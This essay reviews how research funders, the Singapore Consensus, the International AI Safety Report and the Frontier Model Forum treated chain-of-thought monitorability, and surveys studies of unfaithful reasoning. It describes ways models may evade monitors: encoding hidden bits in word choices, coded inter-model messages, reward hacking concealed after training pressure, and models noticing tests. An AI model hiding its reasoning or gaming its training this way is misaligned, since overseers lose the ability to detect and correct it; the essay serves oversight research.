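Open Philanthropy made that connection a month later. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) opened on 6 February, less than three weeks after DeepSeek released R1. Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, mostly in grants of $50,000 to $5 million, and had substantially more available if the applications were good enough. It starred eight of the 21 research areas as favourites, including "Encoded reasoning in CoT [chain of thought] and inter-model communication".

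Open Philanthropy's longer guide for applicants, *TAIS RFP* (2025), gives the reason. Companies were getting better results by letting models compute for longer before answering. Open Philanthropy thought this might help overseers catch bad behaviour, because it "allows us to essentially read their minds". Overseers could lose this advantage if chains of thought did not accurately or fully represent the models' reasoning.

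Open Philanthropy had thus outlined the later case for monitorability, including both the opportunity and its fragility, five months before the position paper. The phrase about reading minds also echoes OpenAI's announcement of o1 the previous September, so the funder's staff were probably closely following what the companies wrote about their new models.

Open Philanthropy gave examples of reasoning that an overseer might want to catch, such as a model working out how to exploit the way its training scores it, or considering whether it has a good opportunity to pursue a goal its developer would not want. The research area covered messages between models as well as chains of thought, because several models might coordinate to break their developers' rules. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that these failures were mostly theoretical. Its best evidence came from Farquhar and colleagues and from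 Mathew and colleagues, who had shown language models learning to send each other coded messages to evade oversight.

### Why proposals had to study encoded reasoning

A team applying under the starred area had to plan some work on encoded reasoning. It could study other kinds of unfaithfulness as well, but not instead. Open Philanthropy took the distinction from a 2023 paper by Tamera Lanham and colleagues, who describe three ways for a chain of thought to be unfaithful:

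- **Post-hoc reasoning:** the model has in effect worked out its answer before it writes the explanation.
- **Test-time computation:** writing more text gives the model more computation, but the words themselves carry no information. A row of dots might do as well.
- **Encoded reasoning:** the words carry information that the model needs, in a form that a reader misses.

Open Philanthropy's example of encoded reasoning is a model that stores an intermediate result by choosing to open with "Sure" or "Alright". A reader sees a pleasantry, but the model can recover the result by rereading its own text. One such choice holds a single bit, but twenty of them scattered through a page of ordinary prose can distinguish 2^20, or about a million, values.

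Open Philanthropy justified the restriction by saying that most research on faithfulness had neglected encoded reasoning, even though it was riskier than other kinds of unfaithful reasoning and easier to mitigate. It is riskier because it lets a model get past the Transformer's limit on sequential steps. The model could hide intermediate results in its text and use them to build a long plan while its monitor read something harmless. A model that settles on an answer before writing anything stays within the limit, and so does one that writes filler text, because filler carries no results from one step to the next.

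Mitigation is probably easier because a code that depends on exact wording is easy to disturb. A developer can have a second model paraphrase each passage before the first model continues. Replacing "Alright" with "Sure", for example, keeps the meaning but destroys the stored bit. Paraphrasing would not affect an answer the model had already settled on. Open Philanthropy suggested, among other projects, a search for paraphrasing techniques that reliably stop hidden information from passing through.

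Under this rule, Open Philanthropy would have rejected a study that asked only whether the coding agent with the leap-year bug admits that the comment "must ship today" influenced it. A study of whether the agent could hide its plan for the failing test in ordinary-looking notes about calendars would have qualified. The rule makes more sense for a funder that wants monitors to work than for one interested mainly in honest explanations. METR and Korbak made similar arguments later in 2025.

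The suggested projects were also up to date. Applicants could look for encoded reasoning in R1 or in Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ, or follow a reasoning model through training to see if and when encoded reasoning emerged. They could also look for settings where it arose naturally from reinforcement learning, since earlier researchers had produced it by training models on examples. A team with a grant from this call could have been testing for drift away from readable language before the position paper warned of it.

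Another starred area, on models that pretend to share their developers' aims during training, also covered chains of thought. Open Philanthropy suggested giving such a model a scratchpad, warning it that the scratchpad was being monitored, and looking for encoded reasoning, ideally while training the model against various monitors. It also suggested telling the model that its overseer could not read French, to see whether the model exploited this. Baker and co-authors published their results on training against a monitor the following month.

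### Getting more of the reasoning into text

Open Philanthropy listed "Externalizing reasoning" separately and without a star. This topic dealt with a different weakness, which is that even a perfectly faithful chain of thought may leave out much of a model's thinking. Much of that thinking can happen within a forward pass, the single run through the network's layers that produces each token. Open Philanthropy wanted ways to train much smaller models that would be very weak in one forward pass and much stronger with a long chain of thought.

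It cited o3, R1 and QwQ as encouraging examples, describing them as achieving impressive results with far fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) than conventional models, which would suggest that some of their ability had moved into the text. This evidence was shaky, since R1 has 671 billion parameters and OpenAI had not published the size of o3. The aim does not depend on it, though, because the less reasoning a model can do without writing it down, the more of that reasoning an overseer can see.

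One suggested project would use a frontier model to insert a chain of thought into training text before each hard-to-predict word, until every word followed from the text before it without sophisticated reasoning. An extremely small model could then learn from the expanded text. It would be too weak to do much in its layers, so it would have to reason in writing. A narrower project would change or filter the training data so that a model could not reason about scheming against its developers without an explicit chain of thought. In either case, applicants had to go beyond what companies already had a commercial reason to do, by widening the gap between a model's performance with and without a chain of thought more than existing techniques did.

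The areas "Externalizing reasoning" and "Encoded reasoning" covered the whole argument, since they correspond to the two parts of the externalized reasoning property in the position paper. Teams working on "Externalizing reasoning" would have tried to make models depend on text for more tasks, while those working on "Encoded reasoning" would have checked whether people could still understand the text.

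Open Philanthropy also prioritised among related topics. It expressed special interest in new architectures that reason in natural language, but marked that area with a dagger, which meant proposals had to meet a high bar. It explained that the idea had attracted more intellectual interest than its practical prospects deserved, and that its staff might lack the expertise to identify good proposals. An applicant who read the marks would have known to examine the reasoning of existing models before trying to design new ones.

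The amount of money behind each choice is harder to judge, because Open Philanthropy set no budgets for individual areas. An even split of the $40 million would have given each area about $1.9 million, or $5 million each if only the eight favourites had been funded.

The call still had gaps. Neither area asked for better chain-of-thought monitors. A team that wanted to build one would probably have applied under "Control evaluations", another starred area, in which one group designs a system to catch sabotage and another tries to get a model past it. Open Philanthropy also praised deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason through its developer's rules, as a promising way to make models safer. It did not discuss there whether such training might make the reasoning less informative to a monitor. The position paper later treated this as a trade-off for developers to weigh.

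The list was open to correction, at least in principle. Open Philanthropy (2025) posted its guide on a forum for alignment researchers and asked for feedback on how it had prioritised the areas. Researchers could apply until 15 April, so anyone who read the March study by Baker and co-authors when it came out still had about a month to submit a 300-word application.

### A call about reasoning models alone

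Schmidt Sciences launched its call on 13 March 2025, three days after OpenAI announced the results of that study. The call, *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025), was devoted entirely to models that use inference-time compute, which is extra computation while they answer. Applicants had until 30 April to submit up to 500 words naming the most critical technical safety challenge or opportunity that the new approach had created and explaining how they would address it. Schmidt Sciences offered up to $500,000 per project for 12 to 18 months, along with computing power and OpenAI credits.

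The passage most relevant to monitoring is in one of the illustrative project ideas, where Schmidt Sciences asked how researchers could evaluate whether chains of thought "remain faithful and monitorable" as companies made more use of reinforcement learning and inference-time compute. It also asked how faithfulness varied with the prompt or context, and whether greater faithfulness led to greater safety in practice. The last question was a good one to ask because researchers might otherwise have assumed that the answer was yes.

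Schmidt Sciences told applicants that its examples were illustrations and should not direct or constrain their thinking. Another example concerned prompting, including attacks that plant instructions inside a chain of thought. Schmidt Sciences therefore gave priority to reasoning models as a whole, rather than ranking monitorability first. It declined to fund anything unrelated to reasoning models and left applicants to argue for the problem they thought most important.

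That design suits a field that is changing quickly. Open Philanthropy's staff had to choose their favourites by early February, before Baker and co-authors published. Schmidt Sciences did not need to know in March which problem would matter most, because applicants had until the end of April to tell it. But a funder using this design risks learning only what its applicants already believe, and some applicants may recast their existing work to fit.

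Schmidt Sciences also wanted quick results from teams that could start in the third quarter of 2025. The OpenAI credits would have been of limited use for testing faithfulness, since OpenAI did not show customers its models' raw reasoning. Applicants could use R1 and other open models instead, and Schmidt Sciences encouraged them to study the full range of available reasoning models.

### What the Singapore writers included

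The first Singapore Consensus came out on 8 May 2025, after both calls had closed to new applicants. Song and colleagues divide safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. They discuss chains of thought most fully in the part on development, where "LLM chain-of-thought faithfulness and legibility" is one of five topics under interpretability.

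In a four-sentence paragraph, Song and colleagues write that a chain of thought does not always represent how a model reached its answer, and that a model could therefore fool its overseers by saying one thing and doing another. Their example is a model that gives a logical argument for an answer it took from a hint, such as the correct option always being "B". They end with a warning about monitoring, that models may learn to obscure their reasoning if training puts pressure on it. Despite the heading, they do not discuss legibility separately. They mention some direction for further work on each of the other four topics, but here they describe only the problem.

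Song and colleagues recommend research on chain-of-thought monitoring in their part on control. A passage on monitoring a system's state lists four things that a monitor can examine: inputs, outputs, chains of thought and internal cognition. It also calls for more research on unfaithfulness in chains of thought. They class all this as conventional monitoring, along with tools such as filters for unsafe text. A separate section on highly capable systems that actively try to undermine control does not mention chains of thought. According to the argument from necessity, the method could help most with such systems.

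Song and colleagues mention chains of thought once more, in a passage on reward hacking. They summarize the March study by Baker and co-authors, including the "let's hack" example and the finding that training can hide such plans. The study was less than two months old when the Consensus came out.

Other references are just as recent. For the example about hints, Song and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, and a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues. They also cite an April 2025 paper on evaluating control measures whose first two authors, Korbak and Balesni, later led the position paper. One Anthropic post in the reference list, on a different subject, is dated 24 April, two days before the Singapore meeting and two weeks before publication. The drafters could evidently add new work within days when someone pointed it out.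 Song and colleagues say they also drew on Anthropic's January list, among other research frameworks, but do not say which passages came from it.

Still, the Singapore writers and Open Philanthropy were worried about different things. The model that follows a pattern of "B" answers shows post-hoc reasoning, which Open Philanthropy had told applicants was not enough by itself. Such a model misleads anyone who takes its explanation at face value, but it may have no long plan to hide. The closing warning about obscured reasoning is closer to Open Philanthropy's concern, though the writers do not distinguish reasoning a model leaves out from reasoning it writes in coded form. A researcher who read both documents would have learned that chains of thought could be unreliable, but would have had to decide alone which kind of unreliability to study.

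### Naming a topic and ranking it

Someone who accepts all of this can still object that naming a problem does not make it a priority. The organisers of the Singapore Conference on AI describe identifying and prioritising research areas as a key goal of the meeting, but Song and colleagues list several dozen topics in no order of importance, from hardware that reports what is running on it to resolving disagreements between users. A government official with money for three projects could not have learned from the document whether chain-of-thought faithfulness should be one of them. A list that broad will usually contain whatever later becomes urgent, so the topic's inclusion is weak evidence of foresight.

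The same objection is decisive against OpenAI's 2023 list, which gave the topic as one example among several. It has some force against Schmidt Sciences, which mentioned monitorability only in an illustration. Even Open Philanthropy starred eight of its 21 areas, and the relevant one concerned a way monitoring might fail. None of these organisations asked for standard monitorability evaluations that developers would run on each new model and publish, which later became the position paper's main request.

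The reply is that all these texts came before the position paper, so their writers could not draw on the judgement of its 41 authors, and they had little evidence to go on. When Open Philanthropy chose which topics to star, the main public evidence that monitoring worked was OpenAI's small test in the o1 system card, which had no comparison group. Starring the topic on that basis was a fairly bold bet for a funder that described the failures in question as mostly theoretical. Offering some money and a prominent place on a list may have been about the right response to what anyone knew in February 2025.

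This defence is weaker for the Singapore Consensus, which cites the March study more than once as evidence that models exploit flaws in their scoring and that training can teach them to hide it. The Consensus omits the study's more encouraging result, that a monitor reading the chain of thought catches more misbehaviour than one that sees only actions. That result was the best reason available in May 2025 to give the topic higher priority, and a policymaker who relied on the Consensus would not have seen it.

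## The view that they acted too late or asked for too little

The first Singapore Consensus said that a model's written reasoning can mislead its overseers, but not that reading it helps them catch more misbehaviour. A critic can start from this omission and argue that consensus documents and funding calls mostly treated unfaithful reasoning as a defect for researchers to study. On this view, the urgent task was to measure and protect the monitorability of current models, because developers could destroy it through ordinary decisions about training and design.

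The coding agent with the leap-year bug shows how the two approaches differ in practice. A researcher who sees unfaithfulness as the problem will ask why the agent never mentioned the comment "must ship today", and how to get a fuller explanation from it. Someone who wants to protect monitorability will want to know, before the company releases the next version of the agent, whether it still writes down its plan to cheat. Researchers will probably still have incomplete explanations to study in a year, but they may no longer have written plans, because the company may have changed its training or architecture by then.

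Treating unfaithfulness as a defect can also lead developers to the obvious but wrong fix of rewarding better explanations. That means training directly on the reasoning, and Baker and co-authors had found that penalising bad thoughts can teach a model to hide them. A company that tried only to improve its faithfulness scores might end up with reasoning that looks more honest but reveals less.

Protecting monitorability also requires measuring it consistently over time. Suppose a monitor catches 90 out of 100 planted acts of sabotage by one model and 72 out of 100 by its successor. If the tasks and the monitor were the same, monitorability has probably declined. If either changed, nobody can tell whether the reasoning became less informative or the test became harder. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked for standard evaluations, and they also asked developers to weigh the results when training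 and deploying models. Critics can judge later documents by whether they took up either request.

### Chains of thought in the January 2025 report

Bengio and the other contributors finished writing the first International AI Safety Report on 5 December 2024, twelve weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview. They had time to cover the new model and did so in some detail. In their chapters on how developers build AI and what it can do, they presented the chain of thought as a way to get better results. They reported that o1-preview answered 70% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly, compared with 49% for GPT-4o four months earlier. They also warned policymakers that such models need much more computing power each time someone uses them.

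Their glossary came closer to the later argument. It defined a chain of thought as intermediate steps that help a model work through a complex task, improving the "accuracy and transparency" of its outputs. But they did not return to transparency when they discussed monitoring. They even noted, in a caption about prices, that OpenAI hid the chains of thought of o1-mini, a smaller version of the model, from its users. They mentioned this because hidden words reduce how many readable words a customer gets for a dollar.

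Bengio and the other experts described ways to detect harmful behaviour from a model's inputs, internal states and outputs. They also warned that a model can give misleading answers when asked to explain its decisions, and said researchers were working on better prompting and training to make such explanations more reliable. This treats the explanation as defective and training as a possible fix, which is the view critics object to. Neither passage covers a monitor that reads a reasoning model's chain of thought, although OpenAI had described one in the o1 system card that September.

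The omission matters more because the same experts acknowledged that there were few alternatives. They wrote that developers could barely explain why a model makes a given decision, and that techniques for interpreting its internal workings were unreliable. OpenAI had just found a partial way around this problem with o1, which reasoned in ordinary language.

OpenAI's small test was weak evidence, and a report for about thirty governments could not reasonably have given it much prominence. But the report could easily have listed the idea as an open question.

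Critics can also cite the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and the other experts described in the report. Precautions that policymakers base on limited evidence may turn out to be useless, but if they wait for stronger evidence, it may be too late to act. Monitorability illustrates the danger of waiting, since strong evidence of a decline would appear only once models had become harder to monitor, perhaps irreversibly.

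### Key Updates and the second edition

The experts did recognise that an annual report was too slow. In the foreword to the first Key Update, published in October 2025, Bengio wrote that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", and that significant changes could occur within months, sometimes weeks. The updates would cover the most important developments between full editions to keep policymakers current.

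That first update was mainly about reasoning models, again mostly because of their capabilities. It covered monitoring their reasoning in three sentences near the end, in a passage on models that behave differently when they detect a test. Bengio and colleagues wrote that a model's intermediate steps could reveal concerning behaviour, and cited the position paper. They called the reliability and "long-term viability" of this approach an open research question, saying, for example, that a model's stated reasoning does not always match its true reasoning.

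That example supports only the doubt about reliability. Doubt about long-term viability is closer to the worry that monitorability might disappear, but Bengio and colleagues did not explain what could make it disappear. The position paper they had just cited describes four possible causes, and developers have at least some control over all of them.

The second Key Update, in November, went further. Bengio and colleagues listed chain-of-thought monitors as one of five kinds of monitoring, along with monitoring of hardware, inputs, internal computations and outputs. They also explained that a model that receives feedback based on its chain of thought may learn to conceal suspicious steps while still producing the unwanted output. An attentive policymaker could have inferred that developers should be careful about giving such feedback, but the update did not say so. Its discussion of chains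 of thought also did not cover the risk from new architectures.

In the same update, Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will test and control their most capable models. These frameworks commonly included tests for dangerous capabilities, thresholds for further action, security measures and options such as pausing deployment. A commitment to keep reasoning readable would fit into such a framework. Bengio and colleagues did not discuss whether any company had made one, although they could have done so without recommending a policy.

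The updates largely solved the problem of speed. Both cited the position paper within about four months of its release in mid-July, well before the next full edition. But neither included chain-of-thought monitoring in its highlights, the part a busy minister or official is most likely to read.

The second full edition followed in February 2026. Bengio and colleagues again recommended no policies, so they could not ask companies to preserve monitorability. They did provide evidence that some models can recognise a test and change their behaviour, which is a closely related problem. Experts in Singapore took up that problem a few months later.

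### What changed in the second Singapore Consensus

On 18 and 19 May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to update the Consensus, and the new edition came out in July. This time the drafters had the position paper to work from. Bengio, one of the paper's authors, was on the steering committee, and another, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, was a contributor.

The 2025 paragraph on chain-of-thought faithfulness and legibility reappears almost word for word, with the same example of a test in which the correct answer is always "B". The main additions are newer citations, including one to the position paper. The drafters cite it for the danger that models under training pressure will obscure their reasoning, but do not mention its recommendations to developers for addressing this.

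The paragraph has moved, however, from being one of several topics under interpretability in 2025 to the chapter on control in 2026, where it directly follows a passage on monitoring AI systems. This is a better place for it, because it now presents chains of thought as a means of oversight. But the drafters did not revise the paragraph to suit. It still omits the finding that monitors catch more misbehaviour when they can read the reasoning, and it still suggests no research. In 2025 the passage on monitoring at least called for more work on unfaithful chains of thought, but the 2026 version only refers readers to the paragraph below.

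The drafters were much more specific on other subjects, such as how to remove dangerous knowledge from models that anyone can download. They reported that the best current methods withstand only several hundred steps of retraining by someone trying to restore that knowledge, and they identified which parts of the algorithms need improvement. A funder could turn that passage into a call for proposals with little extra work, but would have to look elsewhere for research questions about chains of thought.

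The most important changes are in the summaries. The start of the control chapter lists research priorities that recent developments have made particularly important, including "ensuring that written chains of thought remain faithful and monitorable". A note for policymakers similarly calls for work on keeping chains of thought honest and readable so that people can monitor them. This is one of six priorities in the note's section on loss of control, and the note describes all its priorities as the ones that experts judge most urgent.

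This goes further than the first Consensus, which only named the topic. The drafters now also ask that chains of thought "remain" monitorable, which implies that they are useful now and might not stay that way, the central claim of the position paper. So by July 2026 the drafters had adopted the view that critics wanted them to take, at least in these two sentences.

Critics can reply that the two sentences have little supporting detail. The chapter summary refers readers to two sections for more. One contains the old four-sentence paragraph. The other covers highly capable systems that may try to undermine human control, where monitoring could matter most, but it does not mention chains of thought. The executive summary's own short list of critical research priorities also omits them.

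The chapters on risk assessment, development and control do not recommend a standard measure of monitorability or suggest that developers weigh monitorability when they train a model. The closest they come is a general warning that a monitor may become less reliable if developers use its output as a training signal. That warning covers the most direct way to make a chain of thought less monitorable, but it would not help a company decide whether to adopt an architecture that can reason without writing anything down.

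The new priority also came late if it was meant to influence models already in development. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, two months after the Consensus appeared. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), the model showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models.

The drafters could have used one of their own examples to make a stronger case for protecting readable reasoning. When Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model often wrote that it was aware of being tested. Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned. The drafters rightly present this as a problem for evaluation, but Apollo could see the problem because the model had put its awareness in writing. If a later model recognises a test and writes nothing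 about it, evaluators may get equally misleading results with no warning.

### What funders could ask for

The UK AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project about two weeks after the position paper came out, so it is hard to accuse the institute of reacting slowly. But while a grant lets an academic team design a test of monitorability or find out how much training pressure a chain of thought can withstand, it doesn't let the team decide how a company trains its next model. Even a call devoted entirely to monitorability would therefore mainly fund work on measuring it and leave preserving it to the companies.

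A funder can try to influence companies in other ways, and the UK institute was better placed than most to do so. Security on Screen reported in February 2026 that OpenAI and Microsoft had joined the coalition behind the programme. A funder partnered with a developer could, for example, ask for access to intermediate versions of a model. An outside team would need these to see when the model's reasoning became less informative.

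In March 2025, Schmidt Sciences asked how researchers could check whether chains of thought stayed monitorable. A year later it invited proposals for a pilot programme on interpretability. Its *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offered $300,000 to $1 million for projects lasting one to three years, with applications due on 26 May. The maximum was twice what it had offered per project in 2025. Schmidt Sciences wanted new methods for detecting deceptive behaviour in language models and steering them towards truthfulness, and ways to apply such methods in practice.

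The listing doesn't mention measuring or preserving monitorability, but it is only a short summary, and detecting deception is one of the main things people want a chain-of-thought monitor to do. Interpretability could also help measure monitorability. Li and colleagues call a reasoning step faithful only when they have evidence from the network's activations, and this programme could fund better ways to get that evidence.

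The critics object mainly to the timing. A three-year project that began in late 2026 would finish in late 2029. Readable chains of thought will matter less if interpretability eventually lets overseers see a model's reasoning directly, but until then overseers have to depend on what models write. A funder that supports only interpretability is relying on others to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring, which works now.

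### What the industry's own body recommended

The most complete set of requests came from the companies' side. In its brief of 27 January 2026, just over six months after the position paper, the Frontier Model Forum called for both measuring and preserving monitorability. It wanted standard evaluations that would score each model's reasoning for clarity, coherence and faithfulness. Once these existed, it wanted developers to run them and, where appropriate, report the results in their model cards.

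This proposal has a gap, because clear and faithful reasoning is not quite the same as monitorable reasoning. Li and colleagues describe oversight as a series of links from the model's internal computation to its written reasoning, then to the monitor and, for an agent, to the action it takes. Each link has its own limits. A model could do well on all three of the Forum's measures and still get a harmful plan past a weak monitor, so a useful standard would also need to measure how often monitors catch misbehaviour.

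The Forum gave more specific advice on preserving monitorability. It said developers should use monitorability scores when choosing algorithms, data and architectures. For example, a company might reject a change that makes its model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. The Forum also advised developers to prefer architectures that have to write out long sequences of reasoning, at least until interpretability methods can provide similar insight. This goes a little further than the position paper, in which Korbak and colleagues suggested that a company considering an architecture whose reasoning can't be read should weigh that and explain its decision.

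The Forum chose not to recommend that companies publish their models' internal chains of thought, reasoning that public attention would pressure developers to tidy the chains up. This concern is sensible, but the decision leaves outsiders relying on scores that companies calculate from text nobody else can see. That is another reason to want a standard test, since a company that designs its own can choose one on which its models do well.

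The recommendations also leave companies a lot of discretion. The Forum's advice on architecture and training applies only "all else equal", and companies might not follow even a firm recommendation. In their second Key Update, Bengio and colleagues cited a study that found AI companies had been inconsistent in keeping earlier voluntary commitments. The companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content, and worst on protecting their model weights from theft.

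Competition makes this harder. In January 2025 Bengio and the other experts warned that developers under strong competitive pressure have an incentive to do less to reduce risks. If one company turns down a more capable architecture because its reasoning would be unreadable, that company alone bears the disadvantage, and a competitor that adopts the architecture may win its customers. Each company might be willing to keep its models readable if the others did the same, but none may want to go first.

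International documents could have helped with this problem. The 2026 Singapore Consensus highlights "areas of mutual interest", where competing companies and countries can cooperate on safety without giving up much. These include thresholds for unacceptable risk, shared filters for harmful training data, and hardware that can verify whether someone is keeping an agreement. A standard test of monitorability is not included, though it would be a natural addition, especially as employees of three rival laboratories had already jointly asked for one. The Consensus states that it does not mark every such area, so the omission may not mean much. But its steering committee included Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, who was in a good position to know about the brief.

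### Whether a consensus document could have asked for more

Defenders can answer that these documents were not designed to do what critics ask of them. The International AI Safety Report, which has advisers from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, leaves policy recommendations to others. The Singapore drafters describe their text as a scientific consensus on research priorities and "not a policy document". The first Singapore Consensus was likewise presented as a synthesis of points on which a diverse group of researchers broadly agreed.

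A recommendation that companies avoid certain architectures would have needed support from people who work for competing companies and governments. Some of them might have doubted that readable reasoning was worth a loss of performance, and others might not have thought about the question. Documents that need this kind of agreement are often cautious and general, but governments find it harder to dismiss them as the opinion of one company or one group of activists.

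This is a good explanation for the lack of instructions to developers, but not for the lack of attention to measurement. In the January 2025 report, Bengio and the other experts listed gaps in the evidence, such as the lack of common standards for measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. They could make that point without recommending any policy. The Key Updates could also have reported, without recommending policy, that there was no standard test of monitorability. Bengio and colleagues came close in November 2025, when they concluded that the field had few shared metrics of how well safeguards work, but they were writing about safeguards in general.

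The defence is weaker still for the second Singapore Consensus, whose format left room to ask for a standard test and even to offer developers some advice. Designing a reliable test is an ordinary research problem, so a document about research priorities can call for one. The drafters also gave practical advice, writing that evaluation reports should record which version of a system the evaluators tested, how they set up the test and what counted as success. The meeting also produced a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, which gives examples of good practice from industry and includes legibility among its ten principles.

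Defenders might add that an industry body can tell developers what to do, while an international group of experts tells governments and funders why it matters. This could work well if the two referred to each other, but the control chapter of the 2026 Consensus does not mention the Frontier Model Forum's brief. An official who read the chapter would learn that chains of thought should remain monitorable, but not that the industry's own body had already recommended ways to achieve this. The official would so have no particular reason to ask companies whether they were following those recommendations.

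## The view that the priority rose too fast

A sceptic could read the same documents and be glad that their requests were so modest. Open Philanthropy had starred encoded reasoning on little more evidence than one small test by OpenAI, and the position paper followed only five months later. Yet since 2023 other researchers had been publishing experiments in which models' written reasoning left out what had determined their answers. On this view, a committee that takes a year to agree helps the field, because the delay gives a fashionable idea time to fail before anyone calls it a priority.

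Most parts of this argument come from researchers who were making a different point. They criticise the method or how people interpret it, and none seems to have complained that funders or consensus writers took it up too quickly. Several also support monitoring. Ethan Perez and Julian Michael, who co-wrote the 2023 paper that began the worry, signed the position paper. So did four researchers who worked on the 2023 paper's best-known follow-up. Yoshua Bengio also signed the position paper and, in the same month, co-wrote *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*.

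### Hints that models use but do not mention

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions in prompts where the correct answer to every earlier question was in the same place, such as "B". GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter for the next question too, and when it was wrong, they wrote detailed arguments for it. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and the explanations never mentioned the order of the options.

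In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the blogger nostalgebraist explains the logic of the experiment by Turpin and colleagues. In the simplest picture of chain-of-thought, the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer. Turpin and colleagues compared similar cases that differed in one biasing feature. The feature changed the answers without appearing in the reasoning, so it must have acted through something other than the reasoning, which contradicts the simplest picture.

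Those models reasoned only because someone prompted them to. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried a similar test on reasoning models. They included a hint in the prompt that a particular answer was correct, and checked whether models that used the hint acknowledged it. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. METR describes an earlier Anthropic version of the test in which one hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Another was a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system and that the correct answer was A.

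A monitor that relied on the model to mention the hint would have missed about 75% of Claude's uses of it and 60% of R1's. That is a serious failure if using the hint is itself the misconduct, as with a stolen answer. But a model doesn't need to write anything down to read "A" and answer "A", so the experiment reveals little about whether it could carry out a long plan without writing out its reasoning.

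The percentages also depend heavily on how researchers measure them. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 difficult science questions without hints. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 (about 31%) right the second time. If the second run had included a correct hint, a careless researcher could have counted all 16 as concealed uses of it. Anthropic's later work corrected for random guessing, though METR doubted that the correction accounted for cases where the model had already ruled out one or two options.

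*Lie to Me* (2026) reports that reasoning models acknowledged the hints that influenced them 69.7% of the time on average, ranging from 35.5% to 79.4% by type of hint. The rate also depended heavily on the scoring method. For hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people, it was 97.3% when scored by an automated pipeline and 53.9% when judged by Claude Sonnet. A sceptic can fairly say that researchers who cannot agree on whether a chain of thought mentions a hint are not ready to tell governments what to fund. An opponent would reply that this disagreement is why the field needed money for better tests.

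### Unfaithful reasoning without planted hints

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested whether models also reason unfaithfully about ordinary questions. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no 198 times out of 200. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no 126 times out of 200. In one answer it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, although it had compared their latitudes when asked the first question.

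The researchers gave each model 4,834 such pairs, usually with ten attempts per question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42%. Reasoning models had much lower rates, with 2.17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.37% for R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget.

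Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a change of wording might lead a model to recall different facts. They think rationalisation is more likely, partly because they could detect some of the bias in the model's activations before it had written any reasoning. They have not settled which explanation is right.

In a second experiment, they looked for illogical steps in correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. In one answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example for n = 2, found that it failed, and stated that after "careful examination" no solution existed for any n of 2 or more. Without extended thinking, Claude took shortcuts like this in 13 of its 69 correct answers. With extended thinking, it did so in 5 of 114, and R1 did so in 2 of 172.

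The two kinds of unfaithfulness pose different problems for a monitor. Someone who reads one answer about the salt flat sees only a slightly pedantic argument, and would have to compare many answers to see the bias. The bad step in the Putnam proof is visible in the text, and the researchers used a language model to help find such steps. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that chains of thought are better for spotting flawed reasoning than for certifying that an answer is sound. They still call written reasoning a promising basis for monitoring, as long as architectures stay similar.

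They also warn that low rates may matter more as people run a model thousands of times and keep one result, since the answer kept could be the most misleading one. That risk justifies continued measurement, but a rate of a few pairs in a thousand for most of the reasoning models tested is a weak reason to have delayed research on monitoring them.

### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

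Barez and colleagues make a broader argument. They say a faithful explanation has to be sound, has to have helped cause the answer, and has to include all the relevant causes. They doubt that a chain of thought can reliably do this, because a Transformer processes many things in parallel while a written argument follows one line of reasoning at a time. For example, researchers traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found that it combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation. When asked how it got the answer, it instead described adding the digits and carrying the one.

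They also found that many researchers had overlooked the problem. Of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, 244 presented them as a way to interpret the model. The proportion was higher in some fields where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine (16 of 42 papers) and autonomous systems (17 of 27). A doctor who reads a fluent rationale for a diagnosis may trust it more than the evidence justifies.

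This is the best support for the claim that enthusiasm grew faster than the evidence. But most of that enthusiasm was for showing people why a system had reached its answer. A monitor only has to find signs of trouble, which is easier. Barez and colleagues themselves discuss the view that the written steps are part of the computation on hard tasks, and cite Baker and co-authors' work on reward hacking in support of it. They suggest judging faithfulness task by task.

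Their recommendations do not support waiting, either. They want researchers to test whether each written step affects the answer, by removing or rewording steps or by altering the activations behind them. A funder who accepted their whole argument would have had more reason to pay for research on chains of thought in 2025, and also reason to check the sceptics' evidence. For example, Barez and colleagues cite Arcuschin and colleagues for cases in which a model corrects a mistake in its reasoning without saying so, but the only such cases in the June 2025 version of that paper probably came from test problems in the training data.

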